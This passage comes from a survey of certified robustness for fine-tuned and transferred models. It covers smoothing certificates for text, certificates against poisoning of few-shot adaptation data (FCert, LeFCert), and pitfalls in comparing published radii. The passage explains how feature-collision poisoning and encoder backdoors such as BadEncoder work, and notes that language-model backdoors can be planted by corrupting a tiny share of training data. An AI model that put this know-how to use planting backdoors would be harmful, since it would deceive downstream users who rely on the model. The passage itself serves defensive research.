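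A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses the training data to choose how many words to keep in each group, looking for the largest radius that still meets a chosen level of certified accuracy. Both versions use RoBERTa fine-tuned on shortened texts, with 1,000 copies for the prediction and 4,000 for the certificate. Yelp contains reviews with five possible ratings, SpamAssassin contains e-mails, and LUN contains reliable and unreliable news. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy and then, for the smoothed classifiers, the average certified radius in edits.

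| Dataset | No smoothing | Fixed rate, 90% | AdaptDel, at least 90% | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

(The published table has the wrong dataset names on the IMDB and SpamAssassin results, but another table in the paper identifies them.)

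AdaptDel increases the mean radius by 14 to 32 per cent with little loss of accuracy. AdaptDel+ more than doubles the radius on SpamAssassin and LUN but adds almost nothing on Yelp. Much of the larger gain probably comes from deleting more words overall. When its minimum deletion rate was raised to 95 per cent, plain AdaptDel reached a mean radius of 11.58 on SpamAssassin and 9.64 on LUN, with higher accuracy than AdaptDel+ on both. A fixed deletion rate of 95 per cent would be a fairer baseline, since it can certify up to 13 edits.

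Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts a certificate covers rises by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Allowing one more edit multiplies this number by more than a million, so the increase corresponds to about five more edits.

Shorter copies also take less time to process. After a one-off search of 8 to 12 hours per dataset, AdaptDel+ certified a text in 1.8 to 2.5 seconds, compared with 9.3 to 14.6 seconds for masking.

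Edit distance only roughly measures change in meaning, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Inserting "not" is one edit, so a sentiment classifier that labels "the plot was good" positive with a certified radius of 1 must also label "the plot was not good" positive. A paraphrase may change every word and fall outside the radius.

### From labels to open-ended answers

These certificates cover the label that a smoothed classifier returns. *RobustMask* (2025) extends masking to search ranking with a fine-tuned BERT, where the model also chooses among fixed options. A model that writes free text rarely gives the same answer to two different masked copies of an input, so there may be no majority answer to certify.

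*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) identifies two further problems. Changing one word of an answer alters the probabilities of all the words after it, and a harmless rephrasing fails a certificate that requires identical wording. The paper instead certifies that an answer stays out of a predefined set of harmful answers. This certificate covers changes to the training data, not edits to the prompt.

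Some guarantees against prompt edits hold only under extra conditions. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) gives a probabilistic certificate for a smoothed generative model, but it covers only attacks that usually stop working after a certain number of random changes. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies performance on altered versions of an example up to a stated failure ratio. This certificate covers only alterations that were not chosen to mislead the model, so it does not protect against an attacker who searches for the worst one.

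## What can be guaranteed if the adaptation data are tampered with?

If an attacker tampers with the examples used to adapt a model, the model's certified radii remain valid, but the predictions they certify may be wrong. A different kind of certificate guarantees that a prediction stays the same when an attacker alters up to a stated number of those examples. These certificates are easiest to compute for a frozen encoder with a few labelled examples per class, and assume that the encoder has not been tampered with.

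### Valid radii on a poisoned model

Someone building the warbler classifier might download training photographs from the internet, and an attacker could have planted some of them. This is called data poisoning, and the planted photographs can look normal. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) describes a feature-collision attack, in which the attacker makes small changes to a correctly labelled photograph of a chiffchaff until the encoder gives it almost the same features as a particular photograph of a willow warbler. A head trained on the altered photograph will probably label that willow warbler a chiffchaff.

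Certification happens after training, so if a model fine-tuned on tampered data labels nearly all noisy copies of a willow warbler photograph "chiffchaff", that wrong label gets a large and valid radius. Testing on clean, labelled images would reveal widespread damage but could easily miss an attack on a single photograph.

Poisoning can also shrink the radii. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) first tested poisoned images designed to attack ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, these lowered a normally trained network's accuracy on the target class from 92.7 to 0.4 per cent, but lowered a noise-trained network's accuracy only from 88.8 to 88.4 per cent. They then designed poisoned images to reduce the certified radius. These images had correct labels and changes too faint to see, and they cut the target class's average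 certified radius by more than 30 per cent, even for networks trained with SmoothAdv.

### Counting altered examples

Wang and colleagues define the certified poisoning size of a test image as the largest T for which its label stays the same after any alteration of up to T adaptation examples. The attacker may replace those examples with any images, so T is a number of examples, whereas a certified radius is a distance in input space. Neither guarantee implies the other, because the poisoning size covers only changes to the adaptation data and the radius covers only changes to the test image.

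One way to obtain such a certificate is to divide the examples into groups, train a classifier on each group, and take a majority vote of their predictions. An altered example affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote. If ten classifiers vote 8 to 2, an attacker must alter at least three examples to force a tie, so the certified poisoning size is 2.

A pre-trained encoder helps when each classifier has only a fraction of the data, because a head can learn from far fewer examples than a whole network can. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*. They used STL10, which has 5,000 training images, and a voting method that trains each classifier on a random sample. Networks trained from scratch reached 55.9 per cent accuracy, and the average certified poisoning size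 of correctly classified images was 2.8. Linear heads on a frozen CLIP encoder raised these figures to 97.9 per cent and 68.8. Fine-tuning the encoder as well gave comparable results but took far more time and storage.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that, in general, a defence can tolerate more poisoned examples when the learner needs fewer clean ones for the task. The paper proves this conjecture in several cases.

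### Five photographs per class, one of them altered

The proof is even simpler for few-shot classification, because nothing needs to be trained. The encoder is fixed, and the label depends only on the distances between the test image's features and those of a few examples. Altering one example changes only one distance, so the worst case can be found by sorting the distances.

FCert, the method of Wang and colleagues, sorts each class's distances, drops the largest and smallest few, and averages the rest. It returns the class with the smallest trimmed mean. If there are five photographs of each species and FCert drops one distance at each end, it averages the middle three.

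| Class | Distances to the test image | Trimmed mean | Worst case after one alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willow warbler | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Chiffchaff | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 5 |

The classifier returns "willow warbler". To make that class look as distant as possible, the attacker replaces its nearest photograph, at distance 1, with a very distant one. The sorted distances are then 2, 3, 4, 5 and some large number. FCert drops the 2 and the large number, which leaves a mean of 4. Moving the planted photograph further away doesn't change the mean, because FCert drops the largest distance. In the chiffchaff class, the attacker replaces the most distant photograph with a very close one, which lowers the mean to 5. Since 4 is less than 5, the label stays the same even if the attacker alters one photograph in each class.

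An ordinary average lacks this protection. Replacing the distance of 1 with 100 would raise the willow warbler average from 3 to 22.8, so that single photograph would change the label.

If the attacker can put both alterations in the same class, dropping one distance at each end is not enough, because one of the planted distances stays in the average. Dropping two at each end leaves only the median. The attack can then change the willow warbler and chiffchaff medians to 5 and 6, 4 and 5, or 3 and 4, respectively. The classifier still predicts willow warbler in each case, so the certified poisoning size is 2. Wang and colleagues prove that their method always finds the largest possible certified size for this classifier, meaning that some attack with one more alteration changes the label or forces a tie.

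In tests with CLIP and DINOv2, another public image encoder, on bird photographs and two other few-shot datasets, FCert was about as accurate as ordinary few-shot methods when there was no attack. Its certified accuracy (here, the share of test images classified correctly with a certified poisoning size of at least T) was higher than the accuracy those methods kept under one attack.

Another test used 15 bird species with 15 photographs each, and dropped the five smallest and five largest distances. When every class was attacked, accuracy fell from 98.0 per cent to 94.0 per cent with four altered photographs per class, 53.6 per cent with six, and zero with eight. The steep fall comes once the number of altered photographs per class exceeds the number of distances dropped at each end.

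### Adding the class names

CLIP can also compare an image with a written description, an ability that FCert does not use. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) add this comparison in LeFCert, the method presented in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*. LeFCert works as follows for each class.

1. Encode the test image, the class's examples, and a text such as "a photo of a chiffchaff".
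2. Measure the distance p from the test image to each example, and the distance q from each example to the text.
3. Sort the values of p and of q separately, and drop the M largest and M smallest from each list.
4. Compute the score

R = sum of the remaining p + λ × (mean of the remaining q) × (distance from the test image to the text),

where λ controls the influence of the text. The class with the lowest score wins.

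Lai and colleagues want the text to count for more when a class's examples lie close to it, but their formula gives the text distance more weight as the examples move away from the text. This does not affect the certificate, which applies to the formula as written.

An altered example changes one p and one q. For several altered examples, LeFCert bounds the damage by taking the worst case for p and the worst case for q separately, each found by sorting as in the example above. The attacker may be unable to achieve both at once, so the certified number of tolerated alterations can be smaller than the true one. LeFCert then checks every way of dividing T alterations between the predicted class and a rival. If the predicted class's highest possible score is always below the rival's lowest, LeFCert certifies the label deterministically.

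The table gives certified accuracy with five classes and ten examples per class. T is the total number of alterations across all classes. The last two methods in each group rely on an extra assumption about the size of each alteration.

| Dataset | Method | Largest change to each altered example | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 | T = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | FCert | Unlimited | 88% | 84% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
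| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert | Unlimited | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert-L | 0.1 | 76% | 70% | 44% | 6% | 0% |
| CIFAR-FS | LeFCert-LD | 0.1 | 68% | 52% | 38% | 24% | 6% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | FCert | Unlimited | 92% | 88% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | LeFCert | Unlimited | 98% | 96% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | LeFCert-L | 0.1 | 84% | 66% | 42% | 20% | 8% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | LeFCert-LD | 0.1 | 96% | 94% | 74% | 62% | 48% |
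| CUB-200-2011 | FCert | Unlimited | 96% | 88% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| CUB-200-2011 | LeFCert | Unlimited | 96% | 94% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| CUB-200-2011 | LeFCert-L | 0.1 | 80% | 70% | 48% | 26% | 14% |
| CUB-200-2011 | LeFCert-LD | 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 70% | 54% | 28% |

Each figure comes from only 50 test images, so one image changes it by two percentage points. LeFCert's lead over FCert at T = 3, between 18 and 24 points, is too large to be mostly chance. FCert's lead over voting by groups is much less certain. At T = 3 the voting method certified 60, 66 and 66 per cent on the three datasets, and at T = 1 it was slightly ahead of FCert on CUB-200-2011. With unlimited alterations, no method certifies anything at T = 5, when the attacker controls half of a class's examples.

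The comparison lacks an important baseline, a CLIP classifier that uses only the class descriptions. Because it uses no examples, poisoning them cannot affect it, and its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy for every T. Lai and colleagues consider the accuracy of such classifiers limited, but without one in the table, it is unclear how much of LeFCert's advantage comes from its treatment of the examples and how much comes from text the attacker cannot alter.

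A further version, LeFCert-C, certifies a whole set of test images together. It guarantees how many correct predictions will survive, but not which ones. The attacker has to choose one set of alterations for all the images, and the alterations that do most harm to one image may do little to another. In a separate test on Tiered-ImageNet at T = 4, certifying the images together raised certified accuracy from 71 to 85 per cent.

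### Limiting the size of each alteration

LeFCert-L assumes that the attacker cannot change labels and can change each altered image by a length of at most r. It uses a smoothed encoder with a Lipschitz constant of about 0.80/σ. With σ = 1 and r = 0.1, an altered example's features can move by at most 0.08, so each of its distances can change by no more than that. The method tries every choice of T examples, changes their distances by that amount, and takes the worst score. This bound limits the damage even when an attacker alters most of a class, so some images remain certified at T = 5 and T = 7.

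Noise lowers accuracy, so LeFCert-LD puts a diffusion denoiser in front of the encoder. On Tiered-ImageNet this raised certified accuracy at T = 7 from 8 to 48 per cent, but certification took about 70 times as long. On CIFAR-FS, for which Lai and colleagues trained their own denoiser, it reduced accuracy at small T. For the other two datasets they used a public denoiser trained on ImageNet.

They present the 48 per cent as an improvement on baselines that score zero, but those baselines allow the attacker to replace images completely. A length of 0.1 is also very small. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour photograph with pixel values from 0 to 1, it changes each value by about 0.07/255, less than an ordinary image file can record.

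The guarantee may also be weaker than it appears in the table, because it may not account for sampling error. Lai and colleagues estimate the averaged features from 1,000 noisy copies. By the formula in their appendix, the allowance for sampling error at α = 0.001 would be about 0.12 per distance, more than the 0.08 they allow the attacker. Their pseudocode for the bound leaves this allowance out. If the experiments also did, these results are estimates and not certified accuracies.

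*Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) also uses a denoiser, but limits the total length of changes to the training set instead of the length of each change. The attacker can then make small changes to many images or larger changes to a few.

### When adaptation changes the encoder's weights

Sorting distances no longer works after full fine-tuning, because one altered example can influence every weight. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) instead bounds the range of weights that training could reach from any allowed poisoned dataset. If every set of weights in that range gives a test image the same label, that label is certified.

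*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) applies this approach to fine-tuning on retinal scans. The model was pre-trained on three classes, then fine-tuned with a fourth, rarer class whose examples might be poisoned. The guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the original model once about 600 of those examples, or 20 per cent of that class in each batch, could be mislabelled. With any more, the owner could no longer be sure that fine-tuning had improved the model.

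Such ranges can be wider than what an attacker could achieve. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) removes this slack, so if certification fails, a successful attack exists.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* found that fine-tuning only part of a language model greatly reduces latency but weakens the guarantee. Its certificates also showed supervised fine-tuning to be substantially more secure than direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

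### When the encoder itself is compromised

FCert and LeFCert assume that nobody has tampered with the encoder. Wang and colleagues justify this by supposing that a trusted company supplies the encoder, and Liu and colleagues make the same assumption in their experiments.

*BadEncoder* (2021) describes an attack that modifies an encoder so that any image stamped with a chosen pattern, the trigger, gets features similar to those of a reference image from the attacker's target class. A customer who trains a head on this encoder inherits the backdoor even if the training data are clean. With an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and a head for STL10, 99.73 per cent of stamped images got the attacker's label, compared with 10.38 per cent for a clean encoder. Accuracy on unstamped images did not suffer, so a normal accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

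A certificate against poisoned examples does not help here. If the target class is "chiffchaff", a stamped image of a willow warbler has features close to those of the chiffchaff examples. FCert would return "chiffchaff", possibly with the largest poisoning size it can certify, even though nobody had altered an example.

A certified radius for the finished model still protects a clean photograph against any trigger that changes it by less than that radius. But triggers can easily be larger. Changing every value in a 10 by 10 patch by 0.5 produces a change of length about 8.7, far above the radii that current methods certify.

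An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the encoder's training. According to *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, earlier experiments succeeded by corrupting as little as 0.01 per cent of the training data. Wang and colleagues argue that known targeted attacks on pre-training data change the features of only a few chosen images, which would hardly affect average accuracy. Their argument does not address the harm to people whose images are chosen, or cover a supplier who distributes a modified encoder.

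*Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) and *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024) study ways to remove a backdoor from an encoder, but these defences are empirical. Wang and colleagues leave certified few-shot classification with a compromised encoder to future work. Bounding the weights that training on poisoned data could produce could in principle cover pre-training too, but it requires the original data and a record of the training procedure, which someone who downloads an encoder rarely has.

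## How far can published radii be compared and relied on?

Published certified accuracies are comparable only when the models, data and certification settings match, and these often differ for transferred models. A reported gain may come largely from a bigger pre-training set or a more favourable test. Even a carefully measured radius covers only small changes to an input, so it does not show that the model is secure in general.

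### Settings that have to match

Some mismatches change what the radius means. For instance, adding noise after enlarging a small image can make the radius look seven times larger. The radius also depends on the formula. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the two-sided formula, which uses the runner-up's share p_B, can certify an image even when the top label's share of the votes, p_A, is below half. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20, it gives a radius of 0.36σ, while the one-sided formula gives none.

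The number of noisy copies matters most near the largest radius that a vote can certify. At α = 0.001, that limit is 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000. Certifying a radius of 3 at σ = 1.0 allows about 100 dissenting votes among 100,000 copies, but only 3 among 10,000. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies where Cohen and colleagues had used 100,000, which may explain part of the diffusion denoiser's weak result at radius 3.

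Small test sets add uncertainty. For a score of 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 images, 4 with 500, 3 with 1,000 and 1 with 10,000. Testing two methods on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually hard sample then lowers both scores. Abstentions should count as failures. If a classifier certifies 60 of 100 images correctly and abstains on 12, its certified accuracy is 60 per cent, but leaving out the abstentions would raise it to 68 per cent.

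Results also depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that certified robustness varies between seeds by much more than accuracy does, and by more than most published improvements. Networks with better-than-average robustness on one test set were not always better than average on a second. Fine-tuning also involves random choices, such as the starting weights of the new head, so a small gain from a single run is weak evidence that a method is better.

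Sun and colleagues measured the unmodified denoising systems of Carlini and colleagues again, and got lower certified accuracies throughout.

| Dataset and noise level | Radius | Carlini and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0 | 88.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 63.0% | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.75 | 45.3% | 35.3% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 67.8% | 64.4% |
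| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 2.0 | 29.5% | 24.0% |

On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies instead of 100,000. Judging by how steeply certified accuracy falls with the radius, this should lower it by only about one percentage point at radius 0.5, so some other difference must explain most of the six-point gap. On ImageNet, both groups used 10,000 copies, and the choice of test images could explain part of the difference.

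Such repeat measurements are valuable because researchers often copy the figures for rival methods from the original papers, as Carlini and colleagues did. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, is not a substitute for them. Cullen and colleagues note that it covers only bound propagation, whereas most certified results for transferred models come from smoothing.

### How much of a gain comes from the pre-training data

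Extra data can matter more than the choice of method. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Carlini and colleagues, seven refinements of smoothing certify between 67.4 and 71.0 per cent of images at radius 0.25 without extra data. Extra data raises one of them, SmoothAdv, from 67.4 to 74.9 per cent, a gain of 7.5 points, which is about twice the spread among the seven methods. The SmoothAdv paper reports a similar gain.

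In their main result, Qiu and colleagues compare their ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 with older methods, most of which used no extra data. They chose the ResNet-152 because they consider a model's capacity essential for robustness. Their table therefore cannot separate the benefit of pre-training on mixed noise from the benefits of a large network and more images.

Jang and colleagues report an experiment that partly separates the effect of the training method from that of the model. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a ResNet-110 with 1.7 million parameters behind a diffusion denoiser certified 50.2 per cent of images at radius 0.5. Fine-tuning the same classifier with their method, FT-CADIS, raised this to 53.9 per cent. Replacing it with a pre-trained vision Transformer of 85.8 million parameters, tuned in the same way, raised it to 57.2 per cent. The method and the bigger classifier contributed about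 equally, adding 3.7 and 3.3 percentage points. Switching classifiers changed both network size and pre-training data, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped.

Large pre-training sets could also contain some of the test images. A classifier might then recognise a photograph from pre-training under heavy noise, and a denoiser that had memorised it might restore details that the noise destroyed. The certificates would still be valid, but certified accuracy would overstate how well the system does on new images. For example, if a system certifies 60 per cent of new images and 90 per cent of images from its pre-training data, its measured certified accuracy would be 61.5 per cent when 5 per cent of the test set came from that data, and 66 per cent when 20 per cent did.

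Overlap between the pre-training data and the test images is only a possibility. Carlini and colleagues don't report checking for it, but that isn't evidence that it occurred. Researchers could check without certifying anything again, by searching the pre-training data for near copies of the test images and recalculating the average without any test images that have near copies there.

### The best noise level at each radius

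For each radius, published tables commonly give a method's best certified accuracy over several noise levels, so the noise level can differ from one radius to the next. Salman and colleagues did this for denoised smoothing in 2020, and *DiffAug* (2023), which trains classifiers on denoised images, calls the practice standard. The following figures are invented to show the effect.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
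|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 80% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 70% | 55% | 40% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 50% | 42% | 35% | 20% |
| Best at each radius | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

No single classifier has 80 per cent clean accuracy and also certifies a fifth of its images at radius 2, though the last row, the only one a paper would print, seems to describe one. An owner who needs a radius of 2 must use σ = 1.0 and accept 50 per cent clean accuracy.

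The ImageNet results of Carlini and colleagues have the same pattern. Their published row of 71.1, 54.3 and 29.5 per cent at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 uses a different σ for each radius. With σ = 0.25, the system certifies nothing at radius 1.0. With σ = 1.0, it reaches 29.5 per cent at radius 2.0, but only 50.0 per cent at radius 0.5, and its clean accuracy is 60.0 per cent, compared with 82.8 per cent at σ = 0.25. They print the matching clean accuracy beside each figure and give the full results for every σ in an appendix, so a reader can see how each classifier performs across the radii.

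Choosing σ separately for each image also falls short of the combined curve, even when the choice is itself certified. Sun and colleagues applied their dual smoothing to the unmodified CIFAR-10 system with the same three noise levels. Dual smoothing certified 41.3 per cent of images at radius 0.5 and 19.9 per cent at 1.0, while the best fixed σ at each radius certified 57.0 and 28.6 per cent.

Still, the practice makes sense for someone who has already chosen a radius and wants the best system for it. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* recommends it for this reason, provided that the number of noisy copies and α are fixed. The methods compared should also choose from the same number of noise levels, because each extra level gives a method another chance to score well. Carlini and colleagues could have tried more levels without training a new denoiser, but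 they used the usual three.

### Why a few easy images can dominate the average

The average certified radius does not require choosing a radius, but it gives far more weight to near-certainty on easy images than to progress on hard ones. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases an image's radius by about 0.7σ, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing because the correct label still lacks a majority.

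*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* illustrates the consequences with two classifiers for a task with two equally common classes. One always predicts the same class, so its votes are unanimous and it is right on half the images. The other correctly labels 90 per cent of the noisy copies of every image. With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, their average radii are as follows.

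| Noisy copies per image | Always the same answer | 90% correct on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of copies grows. The useless classifier stays ahead beyond 200 copies, and it scores about 1.9 against 1.3 with the usual 100,000.

The paper then tests whether neglecting hard images is enough to produce a leading score. Its training method starts from ordinary noise training and makes three changes:

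1. After a warm-up period, drop every training image whose p_A is below a threshold.
2. Show the remaining images more often the larger their estimated radius is.
3. For each random noise sample, search for a nearby one of the same length that makes the network err, and train on that.

The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5. CAT-RS is the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

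| Training | Average radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise training | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Hard images dropped | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The method with the highest average radius is nine percentage points less accurate than plain noise training. A face recognition system could likewise have a high average radius yet never learn to recognise certain people. The gains at larger radii are real, and the paper accepts that the field has made progress, but it objects that the average hides which images did worse as a result. In seven of the 13 papers it surveyed from 2020 to 2024, the claim to the best result rested on the average radius, without an improvement in certified accuracy at every radius.

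When results use different numbers of noisy copies, the paper recommends publishing the distribution of p_A over the test images, estimated with many copies. One model is better than another if, for every threshold between 0.5 and 1, at least as many of its images exceed the threshold. This ranking should hold for any number of copies, but it works only at a single noise level, because the same p_A gives four times the radius at σ = 1.0 as at σ = 0.25.

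### From Euclidean length to change per pixel

A radius in the ℓ2 norm guarantees very little against an attacker who changes every pixel slightly. If each of an image's d values changes by at most t, the length of the perturbation is at most √(d·t²), or t√d. The label is therefore safe as long as t < R/√d. (Cullen and colleagues state the conversion between norms as a theorem.)

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the square root of this is about 388. If every value changes by the same amount, a radius of 0.5 therefore covers a change of only 0.5/388, or about 0.0013, per value. This is a third of one grey level on the usual 255-level scale, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record. If the attacker instead changes only some values, each by one full grey level, the same radius covers changes to about 16,000 values, or 11 per cent of the total.

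On a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.5 guarantees about 2.3 grey levels per value, seven times as much as on a 224-pixel image, because the CIFAR-10 image has 49 times fewer values. Attack tests often allow a change of 8/255 per value, which can reach a length of 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 on a 224-pixel one. Few published radii for large images are close to 12.2.

Converting in the other direction loses just as much. A method that certifies against changes of up to 2/255 in every value guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 2/255, or about 0.008, because an attacker could put the whole perturbation into a single value. Comparing the two kinds of method fairly requires certificates computed directly in the norm being compared, since a conversion assumes the worst case and may greatly understate what the classifier can withstand.

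### Does certified robustness amount to security?

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, partly because a certificate does not show whether an input is clean or attacked. Both can have a large radius. *MRCert* (2026) describes this problem for patch attacks, in which the attacker can change anything within a small region of the image. If the classifier is already wrong about the clean image, an attacker can craft a patched version that is both misclassified and certified.

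A larger radius on the clean image partly solves this. With smoothing, moving an image by a length r reduces its ideal radius by at most r. A correctly classified image with a radius above 2r therefore keeps both its label and a radius above r after any attack of length r. At σ = 0.5, the ImageNet system of Carlini and colleagues certifies 67.8 per cent of images at radius 0.5, so an attack of that length cannot change their labels. But, sampling error aside, only the 54.3 per cent with a radius of 1.0 are sure to have a certified radius of 0.5 after the attack. *MRCert* measures a comparable guarantee for patches, and on ImageNet improves on an earlier method, VOT, by 8.2 and 3.5 percentage points for patches of 16 and 32 pixels. Neither guarantee helps with images that the classifier misclassifies before any attack.

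Cullen and colleagues also object that the usual certificates cover the wrong changes. The certificates miss rotations, shifts and simple brightening. Adding five grey levels to every value of a 224-by-224-pixel image would hardly be noticeable, yet the perturbation has a length of 7.6. How serious this is depends on the application. An attacker who can submit any photograph doesn't need tiny perturbations, but one who must get an altered medical scan past a doctor may have few other options.

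At 110 seconds per image, a service that certifies 10,000 photographs a day would need about 13 graphics processors running around the clock. Stopping the count early would reduce this to about three. A service that needs only the protection can take a much smaller vote without computing a radius and rely on certified accuracy from a test set, but its operators then won't know which answers have a guarantee.

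Cullen and colleagues warn that attackers can use certificates to guide their attacks. This weakens the case for publishing a radius with every answer, but the radius is still valid.

A remaining concern is what people infer from the word "guaranteed" when they have no clear criteria for judging a certification scheme. For example, a proof on paper doesn't rule out errors in the software. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports three flaws in a published program that certifies radii from Lipschitz constants. Two were programming errors, and the third came from rounding in computer arithmetic. One of the errors matters especially for transfer learning, because someone who supplied a model's initial weights could exploit it to make the program certify inputs that were not robust, even after further robust training. The paper responds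 with a certifier whose code has its own machine-checked proof.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) had earlier argued that certification is worthwhile because attackers limited to small perturbations are a useful model in theory and in practice, and because only proofs can end the cycle in which a stronger attack breaks each new defence. Cullen and colleagues could accept both points and still deny that certification makes a system secure, so the disagreement is mainly about how much of the real threat consists of small perturbations.

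The 2023 paper also states that robustness need not reduce accuracy, because under mild assumptions about the data there is always a function with a bounded Lipschitz constant that is perfectly accurate and robust. The result does not provide a way to train such a function, and LipNeXt still lost clean accuracy when trained for a larger radius.
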